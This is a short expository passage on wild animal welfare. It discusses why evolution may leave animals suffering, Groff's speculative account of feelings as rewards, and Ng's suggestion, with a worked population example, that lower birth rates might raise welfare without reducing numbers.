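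The model also treats feelings as rewards and penalties for particular outcomes. Hunger works differently, because it has to continue until the animal eats. If hunger faded in animals that were often hungry, they would stop looking for food. Other suffering may have no function. An old animal with arthritis, for example, has usually finished breeding, so selection does little to relieve its pain.

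A reader of Groff's summary asked why evolution should maximise E + S when an average animal is far more likely to fail than succeed. Groff answered that an animal compares both outcomes before it acts, but its body uses resources only to produce the feeling that occurs. This explains the equation well, but it assumes that animals weigh future pleasures and pains much as economic man does. Groff agreed with another reader that the argument is very speculative and deserves little weight.

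The argument assumes two kinds of equilibrium. It derives the number of failures from the assumption that the population is stable, and its budget calculation assumes that natural selection has finished adjusting the animals' feelings to their surroundings. The first assumption can hold without the second. For example, a population can keep a constant size in a habitat that people have recently changed, even though its fears and appetites no longer suit the dangers and food it meets.

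Ng also used equilibrium to suggest a remedy. Suppose a life that ends in breeding is worth two units of welfare and an early death is worth minus one. If an adult has ten young and three survive, the young's total welfare is minus one. If it has five and two survive, the total is plus one. Ng argued that lower birth rates need not reduce animal numbers, because in Lotka–Volterra equations for competing species the equilibrium does not depend on the growth rates.

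That result depends on the carrying capacity staying fixed while births fall. Suppose a population has 0.5 births per head each year, and its yearly death rate per head is 0.1 plus 0.0004 for every animal present. Births and deaths balance at 1,000 animals, which is the carrying capacity. If births fall to 0.3 per head, the carrying capacity falls to 500. Ng's claim may hold where a fixed number of nesting sites limits how many adults can breed, but an ecologist would have to establish that for each species. Ng thought interfering with ecosystems was far too risky at the time, and asked only for more research.
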